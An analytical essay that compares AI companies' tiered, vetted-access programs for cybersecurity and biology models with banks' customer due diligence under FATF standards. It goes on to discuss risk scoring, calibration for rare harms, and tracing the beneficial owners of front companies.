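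- An established testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability.
- A smaller firm with no such item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

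Specialized Access, which allows up to 25 users, is for authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. The applicant must show that it is authorized to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each case with the US government.

Anthropic asks about skill and permission, which the documents a bank usually collects would not show. It also prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. This is close to the FATF's requirement for reliable, independent sources. But Anthropic takes the applicant's word on permission for individual tests and on most of the security controls, so a dishonest firm with a genuine accreditation could probably pass.

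Some uses are prohibited at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and physical damage. An earlier version of the rules, in Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, separated activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from high-risk activities with a legitimate defensive use. Only restrictions on the second group could be adjusted through the program. That seems the right place to draw the line, because knowing who a user is helps only when some users have a legitimate reason for the request.

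### Access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and development. The first participants had joined by September 2026, and by November researchers could apply for the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval does not carry over between biology and security, so a security tester with Specialized Access still faces the ordinary biology safeguards.

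OpenAI publishes more about its requirements. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to prove its identity and show that its research purpose fits its institutional mission. The organization also warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. In return, it can use OpenAI's mainline models for approved research. Access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

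The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms. This protects OpenAI financially, but it is not evidence that OpenAI chose its customers carefully.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme for select institutions, in which the company considers their governance, biosafety and security. All these arrangements rely heavily on the institution, which Feldman and colleagues recommend because universities and research companies already vet their scientists through hiring, training and ethics review. The provider avoids repeating that work but inherits any mistakes in it.

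### Google's Fairwind Program

In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced plans for a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners. Google's Fairwind Program followed on 2 September. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) reported that the program had more than 650 partners and named governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms as its first priorities. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialized in finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

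According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company runs background checks on each organization's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and may carry out dual-use tasks only for defense or academic research. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Fairwind has no published tiers, and its priorities make it look more like Glasswing than like Anthropic's current program.

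### What applicants put up with

Many failed checks have ordinary causes, such as a blurred photograph or a name that doesn't match official records. Others result from the rules. OpenAI rejects mobile driver's licenses and digital identity cards, although the FATF now treats a sound digital identity check as a way to reduce risk. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so applicants there cannot qualify, whatever evidence they provide.

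Someone who fails identity verification may never find out why. OpenAI states that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants can try again only if the system offers another attempt. In 2025, a customer named Mike L complained that OpenAI had refused him access without a reason or a retry, even though Persona, the outside firm that checks identities for OpenAI, had confirmed his documents. One person's account can't show how often such refusals happen or whether this one was wrong, but it does show how little a customer can do about a mistake.

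OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It apologized and called the fault its own error, but those users had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of regaining access.

Anthropic is somewhat more lenient. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and one who qualifies only for a lower tier gets access to it while Anthropic continues to review the higher one. Delays are the larger problem. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but is taking longer because of demand, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

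According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development in August 2026. Most researchers in biology and chemistry had to use Opus models instead until the verification program opened more widely and they could apply.

These burdens matter more when competitors gain access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A small testing firm that waits two months for approval may lose clients to a rival that waited two weeks.

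AI providers have a fair argument for keeping some reasons for rejection secret, since a detailed explanation could teach a fraudster which forged document to improve. But that doesn't justify denying every applicant human review. Singapore's banks must give even people convicted of serious financial crimes a clear way to have a rejection reviewed, and an AI provider could do the same without revealing how it detects forgeries.

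### The tiers beside the FATF's measures

The table compares the programs with the FATF's four basic measures and its main enhanced ones. "Absent" means the company's published rules contain no such step, though the company may take one privately.

| FATF measure | OpenAI verification | OpenAI Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI biology research | Anthropic Defense | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized | Google Fairwind |
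|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic:** identify and verify the customer | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial |
| **Basic:** identify the beneficial owner | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Basic:** understand the purpose | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial |
| **Basic:** monitor the relationship | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
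| **Enhanced:** fuller information about the customer | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Present | Present |
| **Enhanced:** source of funds and wealth | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Enhanced:** senior management approval | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial (Specialized only) | Absent |
| **Enhanced:** closer monitoring and more frequent updates | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
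| **Enhanced:** assurance from another institution | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |

The lack of source-of-wealth checks is easy to defend, because a subscriber's wealth does little to predict how they will use a model. The gap on beneficial ownership is more serious. OpenAI's risk screening may look at a company's owners, but none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tells applicants to name them.

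Monitoring counts as partial because the companies look for misuse, or require customers to do so, but don't describe routinely comparing what a customer said it would do with what it then does. A bank's monitoring depends on that comparison. In the last row, Anthropic gets credit for accepting accreditation from an outside body, which serves roughly the same purpose as a first payment from an account at another well-run bank. For Specialized Access, the US government's involvement is the closest equivalent to senior approval.

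### More proof for more capability

The programs in the table appear to be an incomplete version of bank practice, and they also differ in what a customer gets after closer scrutiny. Under enhanced due diligence, a bank examines a riskier customer more closely before providing the same service that others receive. A foreign minister, for example, may have to explain the source of a fortune and wait for a senior manager's approval to open the same current account as a schoolteacher. An applicant for Red Team Access who supplies more evidence gets a more powerful tool than other customers have.

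This difference is smaller than it appears because the FATF treats products, as well as people, as sources of risk. It lists private banking as a higher-risk example. A company that asks for more evidence before unlocking exploit development is also responding to a riskier product. The tiers are therefore compatible with a risk-based approach, but they mostly grade the service and do little to distinguish between the customers who want it.

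Suppose two accredited testing firms apply for Red Team Access. One has had the same owners for ten years. An unknown holding company bought the other firm last month, and most of the firm's staff have left. A bank would probably examine the second firm more closely. Under Anthropic's published criteria, the same accreditation certificate would meet the evidence requirement for both. Reviewers may well ask further questions, and meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee approval, but nothing in the criteria indicates that the two firms would be treated differently.

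The rule for smaller firms is the closest thing in these criteria to enhanced due diligence. A firm without a recognized credential must supply four kinds of evidence to get the access that an established firm can get with one, much as a bank would scrutinize a less familiar customer more closely for the same service. But the extra scrutiny depends on how little is known about a firm, so it would not apply to a well-known firm that had given cause for concern.

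The two approaches are harder to reconcile after a customer is approved. A bank watches a customer who needed enhanced checks more closely, while an AI company relaxes some of its automated refusals for a customer who has passed its strictest checks, just when that customer becomes able to do the most harm. The company has to do this because the refusals would block the work the customer was approved for. But a bank that stopped blocking suspicious payments for everyone who passed enhanced due diligence would need some other protection. Anthropic tightens the security controls above Defense Access and caps the number of users, which makes it harder for outsiders to get in, but neither step would reveal that an approved team had started attacking systems without permission.

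### Are tiered accounts a better precedent?

The AI programs expand access as the evidence about a user improves, much as tiered bank accounts raise a customer's limits with better evidence of identity. Also as with tiered accounts, applicants who fall short of Anthropic's requirements for a tier keep access to the generally available models and any lower tier they qualify for.

AI providers mainly limit the kinds of work a model will do, whereas banks limit amounts. Fable 5.1 will find security flaws for any user but will write exploits for almost none, regardless of how many requests they make. This avoids the weakness of a simple cap on questions. However, the provider must draw the line between tasks correctly, and there is no equivalent of a €500 ceiling that anyone can check.

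The evidence needed to move up a tier also differs. Someone with a basic bank account produces a better identity document, whereas a security tester shows skill, permission and a secure workplace. Red Team Access and Daybreak Red are open only to organizations, so an independent researcher cannot apply, even if fully identified and highly skilled. Better identity systems would not help these researchers, though they could help the bank customers CGAP worries about, who stay in the lowest tier because they lack documents.

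Tiered bank accounts and AI access programs differ most at the highest tier. For bank customers, this is an ordinary account, held by millions of people and subject to standard checks, whereas the highest tier of an AI program gives specially approved organizations abilities that the provider considers too dangerous for everyone else. Tiered accounts are therefore a good precedent for letting most users in with light checks and a restricted model, and for letting them earn more access. They don't show how to treat users who have reached the highest tier. Enhanced due diligence is still the better model for that, because it involves examining the individual customer and monitoring them more closely afterwards.

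If a provider relied on tiered accounts alone and approved a customer who went on to cause a disaster, its only defense would be that the customer had produced every required document. To show reasonable care, it would probably also need to explain why it judged that customer safe enough for the tier. OpenAI publishes the factors it considers and Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts, but neither publishes how it weighs one applicant's risks against another's.

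## Scoring the risk of customers and products

Banks usually score a customer's risks numerically. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) calls this client risk profiling and defines it as a function that takes what a bank knows about a customer and returns a risk level, such as low, medium or high. The bank uses this level to help decide how closely to check the customer and how soon to review the file again.

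### From risk factors to a rating

The simplest scoring function is a weighted sum. The bank scores the customer from 1 to 5 on four factors: the type of customer, the countries involved, the product, and the delivery channel, meaning how the customer reaches the bank (in a branch, online or through an intermediary). It multiplies each score (s) by a weight (w) and adds up the results. The weights add up to 1.

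R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Suppose a bank treats a total score below 2 as low risk, 2 to just under 3.5 as medium, and 3.5 or more as high. It applies simplified due diligence to low-risk cases, standard to medium and enhanced to high. A foreign minister visits a branch to open a basic current account, and a restaurant applies online for an account that will take large cash deposits. The scores and weights below are invented.

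| Factor | Weight | Foreign minister | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.35 | 5 | 3 |
| Country | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Delivery channel | 0.15 | 1 | 3 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **2.65** | **2.75** |
| **Rating from the sum** | | Medium | Medium |
| **Rating after override** | | High | Medium |

The minister's total score is slightly lower than the restaurant's, because a plain account and a branch visit offset the highest possible customer score. But the FATF requires extra measures for every foreign politically exposed person, so a bank that relied on the total would not meet the standard.

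Different weights would not solve the problem. If one factor scores 5 and the other three score 1, the total is 1 + 4w, where w is the weight of the extreme factor. To reach the high-risk cut-off of 3.5, that factor needs a weight of at least 0.625, and only one factor can have a weight that large because the weights sum to 1. With four equal weights, the total would be 2. The bank could lower the cut-off to 2, but then a customer who scored an unremarkable 2 on every factor would also count as high-risk.

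Banks therefore add overrides, which set a minimum rating whatever the total score. One override might rate every foreign politically exposed person as high-risk, and another might do the same for any customer who scores 5 on any factor. Either would move the minister to high and leave the restaurant at medium. But overrides are blunt. If heavy use of cash triggered a high rating, every kebab shop would get enhanced checks, and staff would have less time to check the minister.

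A bank can also multiply scores. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model for the probability that a customer's occupation was high-risk and the probability that the customer was, then multiplied the two to rank customers. A customer who scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets only 0.09. Multiplication makes sense when harm requires two things at once, but it hides a single extreme factor even more than averaging does.

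A risk rating can go out of date whatever formula produced it. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes older systems in which the rating a customer received on joining could stand for years, even if the customer's transactions had changed completely.

### Risk before and after controls

Compliance staff call the risk before any controls *inherent* and the risk that remains after them *residual*. If a product would cause €100,000 of expected harm a year without controls, and the controls prevent 80% of it, the residual harm is €20,000. Regulators make the same distinction for whole firms. Under a draft EU standard, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 5 Group-wide risk assessment*, a financial group's score combines the residual scores of its member firms.

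A bank that confuses inherent risk with residual risk can reason in a circle. Suppose it rates a customer high-risk, monitors the account closely, and concludes that the residual risk is only medium. If it then reduces monitoring to the level meant for medium-risk customers, the residual risk goes back up. The bank should therefore use the inherent rating to set the strength of its controls and the residual rating to check whether those controls are enough.

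### How good are expert weights?

In many banks, experts choose the factors, weights and cut-offs. Their governments may offer little guidance, although the FATF requires countries to understand where laundering risks lie. *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risk* (Ferwerda and Reuter, 2024) examined the published assessments of eight systemically important countries and found none that showed more than minimal competence. Most relied largely on expert opinion and collected it badly.

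The experts' own judgment did poorly in the most direct test. In *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023) gave descriptions of 12 real cases to 80 bank specialists, who had an average of 6.7 years' experience, and 75 postgraduate business students with none. Half of the cases had ended in a conviction for money laundering. Participants judged whether each case involved laundering that might lead to a conviction, and said how sure they were.

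The specialists were right 50.1% of the time and the students 51.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The specialists suspected laundering in about 66% of their judgments, whether or not the case had ended in a conviction. Their average confidence was about 69%, and when they were completely certain, they were right about 65% of the time.

The test was probably harder than a bank's daily work. The researchers had given eight of the 12 cases high-risk features for customer, product and country, so the usual warning signs couldn't separate the guilty from the rest. An acquittal also doesn't prove that the money was clean. The specialists might do much better at telling a suspicious company from an ordinary pensioner. But the result is discouraging for enhanced due diligence, which mostly means choosing among customers who already look unusual.

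Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Experts’ Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, surveyed 1,497 specialists and found that they often rely heavily on their employer's predefined framework. A mistake in the framework may therefore persist even when a person reviews each rating.

Asking experts to compare customers, rather than rate each one, can at least make their judgments more consistent. Two investigators may disagree about what "high risk" means but agree on which of two customers is riskier. Huang and Perez (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, used such comparisons to build a score for a large financial institution. They showed investigators four invented customers at a time and asked which was the riskiest and which was the least risky. The riskiest got +1, the least risky −1 and the other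 two 0. They changed the groups of four between questionnaires and averaged each customer's results.

They then converted that average into a risk score, y, between −1 and 1. If all scores are equally common, the expected average for a customer in groups of four is:

((1 + y)/2)³ − ((1 − y)/2)³

A customer whose average is about 0.41 therefore has a score of 0.5. Huang and Perez trained a model on 188 invented customers with 24 characteristics each, and it classified 89% of 52 test customers as the experts would have. The method thus reproduces the experts' shared judgment, including any mistakes they share.

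### Models that learn the weights

A statistical model takes its weights from past cases, and credit scoring shows how this works when those cases are good. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) gives an example in which borrowers receive whole-number points on five characteristics, and having at least one real-estate loan takes a point off. A total of 10 points corresponds to a risk of serious delinquency above 10%, and a lender could send such applicants for extra review. This cut-off is tied to a probability of delinquency, whereas someone chose the 3.5 in the weighted sum above without tying it to a probability.

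Machine-learning models can also combine factors in ways that a sum cannot. A system that counts red flags may rate two customers alike because they trigger the same flag. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two customers are both flagged for sending or receiving money abroad, but one is a teacher who received a single small transfer, and the other is unemployed and sends out five times as much money as comes in.

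Good studies of customer rating on real bank data are scarce. Jensen and Iosifidis found that researchers who had labelled customers for training had very few of them. Colladon and Remondi, for instance, used 288 clients of an Italian firm that buys unpaid invoices, labelled by whether they had links to a laundering trial. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues used 181 clients of a Mexican institution and held none back for testing. They found long-standing clients riskier, but *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) gives a newly opened account held by a foreign customer as a common sign of higher risk. Both could be true in their own settings, so a bank should be wary of borrowing another institution's weights.

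*Improving client risk classification with machine learning* (Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard, 2024) is the study closest to an ordinary bank's task. It uses a bank's data on small and medium-sized firms to predict which clients would later make suspicious transactions. Adding the firms' accounts and credit scores greatly improved accuracy and made it easier to cut false alarms without missing more suspicious cases. The bank could easily get this information but had not included it in its usual checks.

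The best evidence comparing models with the rules they would replace concerns transactions. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 13,782 transactions from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They tested it on 4,967 later transactions, of which the bank had reported 147 to the authorities. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen reported transaction above a randomly chosen unreported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

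The DNB model had an AUC of 0.907. To find 95% of the reported transactions, staff following its ranking would have had to check 36% fewer transactions than under the bank's existing system. To find 80%, they would have had to check 51% fewer. But the AUC fell to 0.822 among transactions that the bank's rules had already flagged. Like Ogbeide's specialists, the model did worse when every case looked unusual. Jullum and colleagues note that the same approach could score customers with little extra effort, though they did not test this.

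*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) tests models that rank a Norwegian insurer's claims by suspicion of laundering. The data included about 2.5 million ordinary claims and only 148 that the insurer had both refused and reported for suspected laundering. The 2–6% of claims that the best model ranked highest contained about 65% of the reported cases, compared with the 4% expected from random selection. The model also beat the insurer's existing rules, by a margin the insurer keeps confidential. But its average precision, which reflects how many of the highly ranked claims are reported cases, was only 2.3%.

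Two more studies used a synthetic dataset from Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, covering 195,789 customers, 2.82% of them labelled high-risk. Yang and colleagues found that counting red flags gave an AUC of 0.830. An algorithm that looks for unusual customers without needing labels reached 0.898, and their own system, in which a language model reads the red flags alongside the customer's profile, reached 0.923. Namdar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Money Laundering Machine Learning Pipelines*, reached 0.961 with a model trained on the bank's labels. The two teams tested on different samples, so small differences between their results mean little. In both studies, a high AUC means close agreement with the bank's own ratings, not success at finding launderers. If the bank rates some group of customers too harshly, a model that agrees with it will do the same.

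### Learning from earlier suspicions

A lender can eventually check its credit scores against what borrowers did. If it estimates that each of 100 borrowers has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year, about five should default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes comparing predicted with observed outcomes in this way to measure a scorecard's accuracy. But a bank that reports a suspected launderer may never learn what happened. Even the cases it flags are unreliable evidence of laundering, because investigators who see many false alarms may flag some transactions out of caution, according to *AMLgentex* (2025). Court records show no prosecution for money laundering in any of the insurer's 148 cases.

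The missing cases are harder to deal with, because a customer whom nobody has reported is not necessarily innocent. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) models this by assuming that each fraudster escapes detection with the same probability, η, and that no innocent customer is labeled as a fraudster. If a bank has 100 launderers and η is 0.8, about 20 of them will be labeled in its records, and a model trained on those records will learn from the other 80 or so as examples of good behavior.

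Suppose a bank has 100 launderers among its customers but knows of only 20, and a model catches 18 of those 20, or 90%. If the bank missed the other 80 purely by chance, the model should catch about 90% of them too. But a bank tends to find the kind of laundering that its rules are designed to detect. If the model catches only 20 of the other 80, its true detection rate is 38%, but the rate calculated from the bank's records will still be 90%.

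Investigations can also reinforce an existing mistake about which customers are risky. Suppose two groups of the same size each contain ten launderers, but the bank investigates the first group twice as thoroughly and finds six launderers there and three in the second. A model trained on these results will rate the first group as twice as risky, and the bank will investigate it even more. If the first group consists of foreign customers with new accounts, the honest ones will face extra checks because the bank investigated their group more thoroughly to begin with.

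### Why most flagged customers are innocent

Even an accurate score flags mostly innocent people when launderers are rare. Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 is a launderer, and a score catches 90% of launderers while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. In a bank with 100,000 customers, it catches 90 of the 100 launderers. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 honest customers, which is 4,995 people. The share of flagged customers who are launderers is:

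90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

The score is still useful. A flagged customer is about 18 times as likely to be a launderer as a customer picked at random, and only about 1 in 9,500 unflagged customers is a launderer. This justifies looking more closely at flagged customers but not closing their accounts, because the bank would turn away about 55 honest customers for every launderer.

At two hours each, a closer look at all 5,085 flagged customers would take 10,170 hours, slightly more than the 10,000 the imaginary bank has for a whole year's checks. Reducing false alarms would raise the share of launderers among flagged customers more than catching the last few launderers would. The share would rise to about 8% if the score wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers instead of 5%, but would be only 2% if it caught all 100 launderers and still flagged 5% of honest customers.

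A second check can make the results much more accurate. Suppose enhanced due diligence also catches 90% of launderers and wrongly suspects 5% of honest customers. Of the people the score flagged, 81 launderers and about 250 honest customers would fail the second check, so roughly one in four of those who failed both would be a launderer. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and the second adds very little if both rely on the same forged company documents.

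### A score for AI access

An AI provider could build a similar score, using the model's measured capability to rate product risk and the applicant's evidence to rate customer risk. The delivery channel also matters, so a business that reaches Mythos only through Claude Security would get a lower risk score than one with direct access.

Product risk is in some ways easier to measure for an AI model than for a bank account. Before releasing a model, the provider can count how often it writes a working exploit for a set of test systems, first without safeguards and then with them. The rate without safeguards is closer to inherent risk, and the rate with them is closer to residual risk. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so they have the same inherent risk but different residual risks. These tests don't measure how many customers would want to write an exploit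 for a criminal purpose.

For customer risk, the provider could score evidence of identity, ownership, skill, permission, workplace security and past conduct. But averaging this score with the capability score could give the same result for customers who need very different treatment. Suppose both scores run from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest). A stranger with no evidence (5) who wants a harmless model (1) averages 3, and so does a thoroughly vetted security team (1) that wants the most dangerous model (5). The stranger needs almost no checking, while the provider should monitor the team's account closely in case someone steals it or an employee misuses it.

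A five-point scale also hides how far apart the possible harms are. Suppose the stranger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the harmless model and causing $1,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $1. If the vetted team has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing its model but could cause $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10,000. Both cases scored 3, but multiplying the probability by the damage in dollars shows that the team's expected damage is 10,000 times higher.

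AI companies set minimum requirements that work much like overrides, such as Anthropic's rule that only organizations can get Red Team Access. The published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no weights, cut-offs or error rates, and outsiders cannot tell whether these companies use a numerical score.

Banks keep much of this secret too. Huang and Perez withheld the names of the 24 characteristics in their model to protect the institution. An AI provider has a similar reason not to publish its scoring weights, since a fraudster could design an application around them. But it could publish how many applicants it rejected, how many rejections it later reversed, and how many approved customers it removed for misuse without helping anyone deceive it.

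### Calibration when the worst harms are rare

A provider's risk scores are calibrated if about 1% of the customers given a 1% chance of misuse do misuse the model. Nobody can check this directly for disasters that have not happened, and a clean record is weak evidence of a very low misuse rate unless there are many customers. If the true rate of misuse is p, the chance of seeing none among n customers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3/n. So even if none of the roughly 200 organizations in Project Glasswing misused the model, a misuse rate of about 1.5% could not be ruled out at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million customers with no misuse, and the provider would have to be sure of detecting any misuse that occurred.

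Milder misuse is more common than severe misuse, and examples of it may help a model detect the severe cases. When Goldar and colleagues trained their model only on suspected laundering, it found about 53% of the cases within the review budget. Adding more than 3,000 claims that the insurer had investigated for fraud raised this to 65%. An AI provider could likewise learn from stolen logins, false statements in applications and attempts at ordinary cybercrime. However, the insurer's laundering cases all involved suspected fraud as well, so the two had a lot in common. Someone planning a biological attack may have little in common with someone running a phishing scam, and may carefully avoid breaking minor rules.

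The provider could also review some customers at random, regardless of their scores. This would show how much misuse the scoring fails to detect and avoid the feedback loop in which a bank finds launderers only where it already looks. Random reviews of ordinary users would find few serious cases and intrude on many innocent people, so they make the most sense in the highest tiers, where the few customers have agreed to conditions.

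A provider could estimate its detection rate without waiting for a crime by hiring testers to apply as a front company or a security firm with forged references, and counting how many get through. The rate would cover only the tricks the testers had thought of. Jensen and Iosifidis make a similar point about Cao and Do, who added 25 simulated laundering accounts to data from a Vietnamese bank. Cao and Do's method picked out some of the accounts easily, but the result may depend heavily on how they designed the simulation.

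For the rarest harms, the provider will still have to rely on expert judgment. It can ask reviewers for comparisons, as Huang and Perez did, and tell them how their earlier decisions turned out, as Ogbeide and colleagues recommend for bank specialists. Neither method will produce a trustworthy estimate that a particular applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster.

### Should severity override a low probability?

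Ogbeide and colleagues describe the FATF's framework as based on both the likelihood of laundering and its consequences. On their reading, a bank may report a transaction either because laundering is likely or because the consequences would be severe if it were laundering.

The argument is stronger for AI, where the range of possible harm is wider and the probabilities are less certain. Even if the provider in the example above had overestimated the vetted team's chance of misuse a hundredfold, the team would still account for 100 times as much expected damage as the stranger. A provider can therefore be fairly confident about which model needs stricter checks, even if it has little idea how likely any one customer is to misuse it.

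Taken too far, the same argument would exclude everyone. Any applicant has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, and if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, no evidence will be good enough to approve them. Refusing access can also do harm, because defenders like Glasswing's partners would find fewer security flaws without the model. A severity override should therefore set the minimum depth of the checks, and the decision on access should depend on their results.

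An override of this kind would take fairly little work. If 1% of a provider's customers want exploit development, the provider can examine that 1% closely and leave the rest alone. It doesn't have to predict which customers are dangerous before deciding whom to examine. In banking, that prediction has been hardest, for both specialists and their models, among customers who already look unusual.

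## Front companies and the search for the real owner

A bank can score a front company carefully and still rate the wrong customer. The company may have a clean record, a director with a genuine passport and a believable business plan, yet exist only to hide who is buying the service. Recommendation 10 therefore requires the bank to identify the company's beneficial owner, who must be a natural person, not another company. The main exception covers listed companies that must disclose their ownership, along with their majority-owned subsidiaries.

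### The FATF's three steps

The Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10 gives banks three steps for identifying a company's real owner. The steps are often called a cascade because a bank moves to the next one only if the previous one has not settled who the owner is.

1. The bank looks for anyone with a controlling ownership interest. Countries may define this by a threshold, which the FATF caps at 25%.
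2. If nobody owns that much, or the bank doubts that the people who do are really in charge, it looks for control by other means. A founder with few shares may have the right to appoint the board, for example, or a lender may be able to dictate the company's decisions.
3. If the bank still finds nobody, it identifies the senior manager, such as the chief executive.

The third step gives a weaker answer, because a chief executive can explain what the company does and take responsibility for it but may be following the orders of someone the bank has not found. A bank that writes down the chief executive's name because the ownership chart was too complicated has skipped the second step.

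Nobody owns a university or a charity, so the senior manager may well be the right person to identify. AI companies will meet this case often, because their biology programs are largely for research institutions.

Under the slightly different American rules, a bank must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company. It must also identify one person with significant responsibility for running the company, even when it has identified the owners.

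### One chain, four answers

The first step sounds like simple arithmetic, but the result depends on how the bank counts shares that someone holds through another company.

Suppose a security-testing firm applies for an account. A holding company owns 40% of the firm, Ben owns 15%, and nine employees own 5% each. Ana owns 60% of the holding company and Carl owns the rest. Ana and Ben have agreed to vote together. The table shows four ways to work out Ana's share of the testing firm.

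| Method | Calculation | Ana's share | Above 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply along the chain | 60% × 40% | 24% | No |
| Attribute the majority holder's whole stake | All of the holding company's 40% | 40% | Yes |
| Multiply, then add the ally's shares | 24% + 15% | 39% | Yes |
| Attribute, then add the ally's shares | 40% + 15% | 55% | Yes, and a majority |

Multiplying the ownership stakes gives each person's share of the money. If the testing firm pays a dividend of €100,000 and the holding company passes on everything it receives, Ana gets €24,000 and Carl gets €16,000. Attribution is about who controls the votes. Ana can outvote Carl inside the holding company, so she decides how it votes its entire 40% stake in the testing firm, and Carl has no say in that decision.

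A bank that only multiplied would find nobody above 25%, since Ana would have 24%, Carl 16%, Ben 15% and each employee 5%. If the bank then gave up too easily on the second step, it would name the firm's managing director in its file, even though Ana and Ben can together outvote everyone else.

When someone holds shares through several chains, the bank multiplies along each one and adds the results:

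share = Σ (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)

Here each s is the percentage held at one level of a chain, and the sum covers every chain that leads to the same person. If Ana bought one employee's 5% through another company she owned outright, her total would rise from 24% to 29%, and even the bank that only multiplied the percentages would have to name her.

Longer chains of companies widen the gap between a person's financial stake and their control. Someone who owns 51% at each of three levels can direct every company in the chain, but their stake in the bottom company is only 0.51³, or about 13%. Extra layers are also cheap. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, put the price of a shell company, which has no substantive business of its own, at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

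British law deals with this by attribution. A person with a majority stake in one company counts as holding everything that company holds, and people who have agreed to use their rights together each count as holding the combined total, so Ana and Ben would both count as holding 55%. The European Union's regulation starts by multiplying stakes but also covers anyone who controls a company that holds a large enough stake, so Ana would count there too.

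### Stakes just below the threshold

Small differences in wording can decide whether a bank has to name anyone. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that a "person with significant control" in the UK may be someone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions. Four partners with exactly 25% each would all fall outside the shareholding test. The EU's new regulation applies at 25% or more, so it would cover all four.

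Someone who secretly owns a whole company could also spread the shares among nominees. To keep every visible holding from meeting the threshold, the owner would need at least four nominees under a "more than 25%" rule, five under "25% or more", and eleven under "10% or more". The law still treats the shares as belonging to the person behind the nominees, so the split works only if the bank never learns of the arrangement, and a bank that looks only at percentages probably won't learn of it.

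A lower threshold would make hiding harder, since each extra nominee must be paid and might talk. It would also create more work with honest companies, because up to ten people can meet a 10% threshold, compared with four at 25%. The second step of the cascade handles small stakes better, but it depends on judgment. Five shareholders with 20% each may be friends who started a business together, or nominees who all bought their shares in the same week with money from one lender.

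### Ownership registers in late 2026

A bank can ask a company who owns it, but the bank needs some way to check the answer. Recommendation 24 makes this partly the government's job. Since the FATF strengthened it in March 2022, countries must ensure that the authorities can quickly get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about who owns companies, either from a register held by a public body or from another mechanism that works equally well. The FATF does not require countries to open this information to the public.

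The United States has largely abandoned its register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, but an interim rule in March 2025 exempted American companies. The U.S. Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the exemption would be permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. The final rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). Foreign companies covered by the rule must still report their foreign owners.

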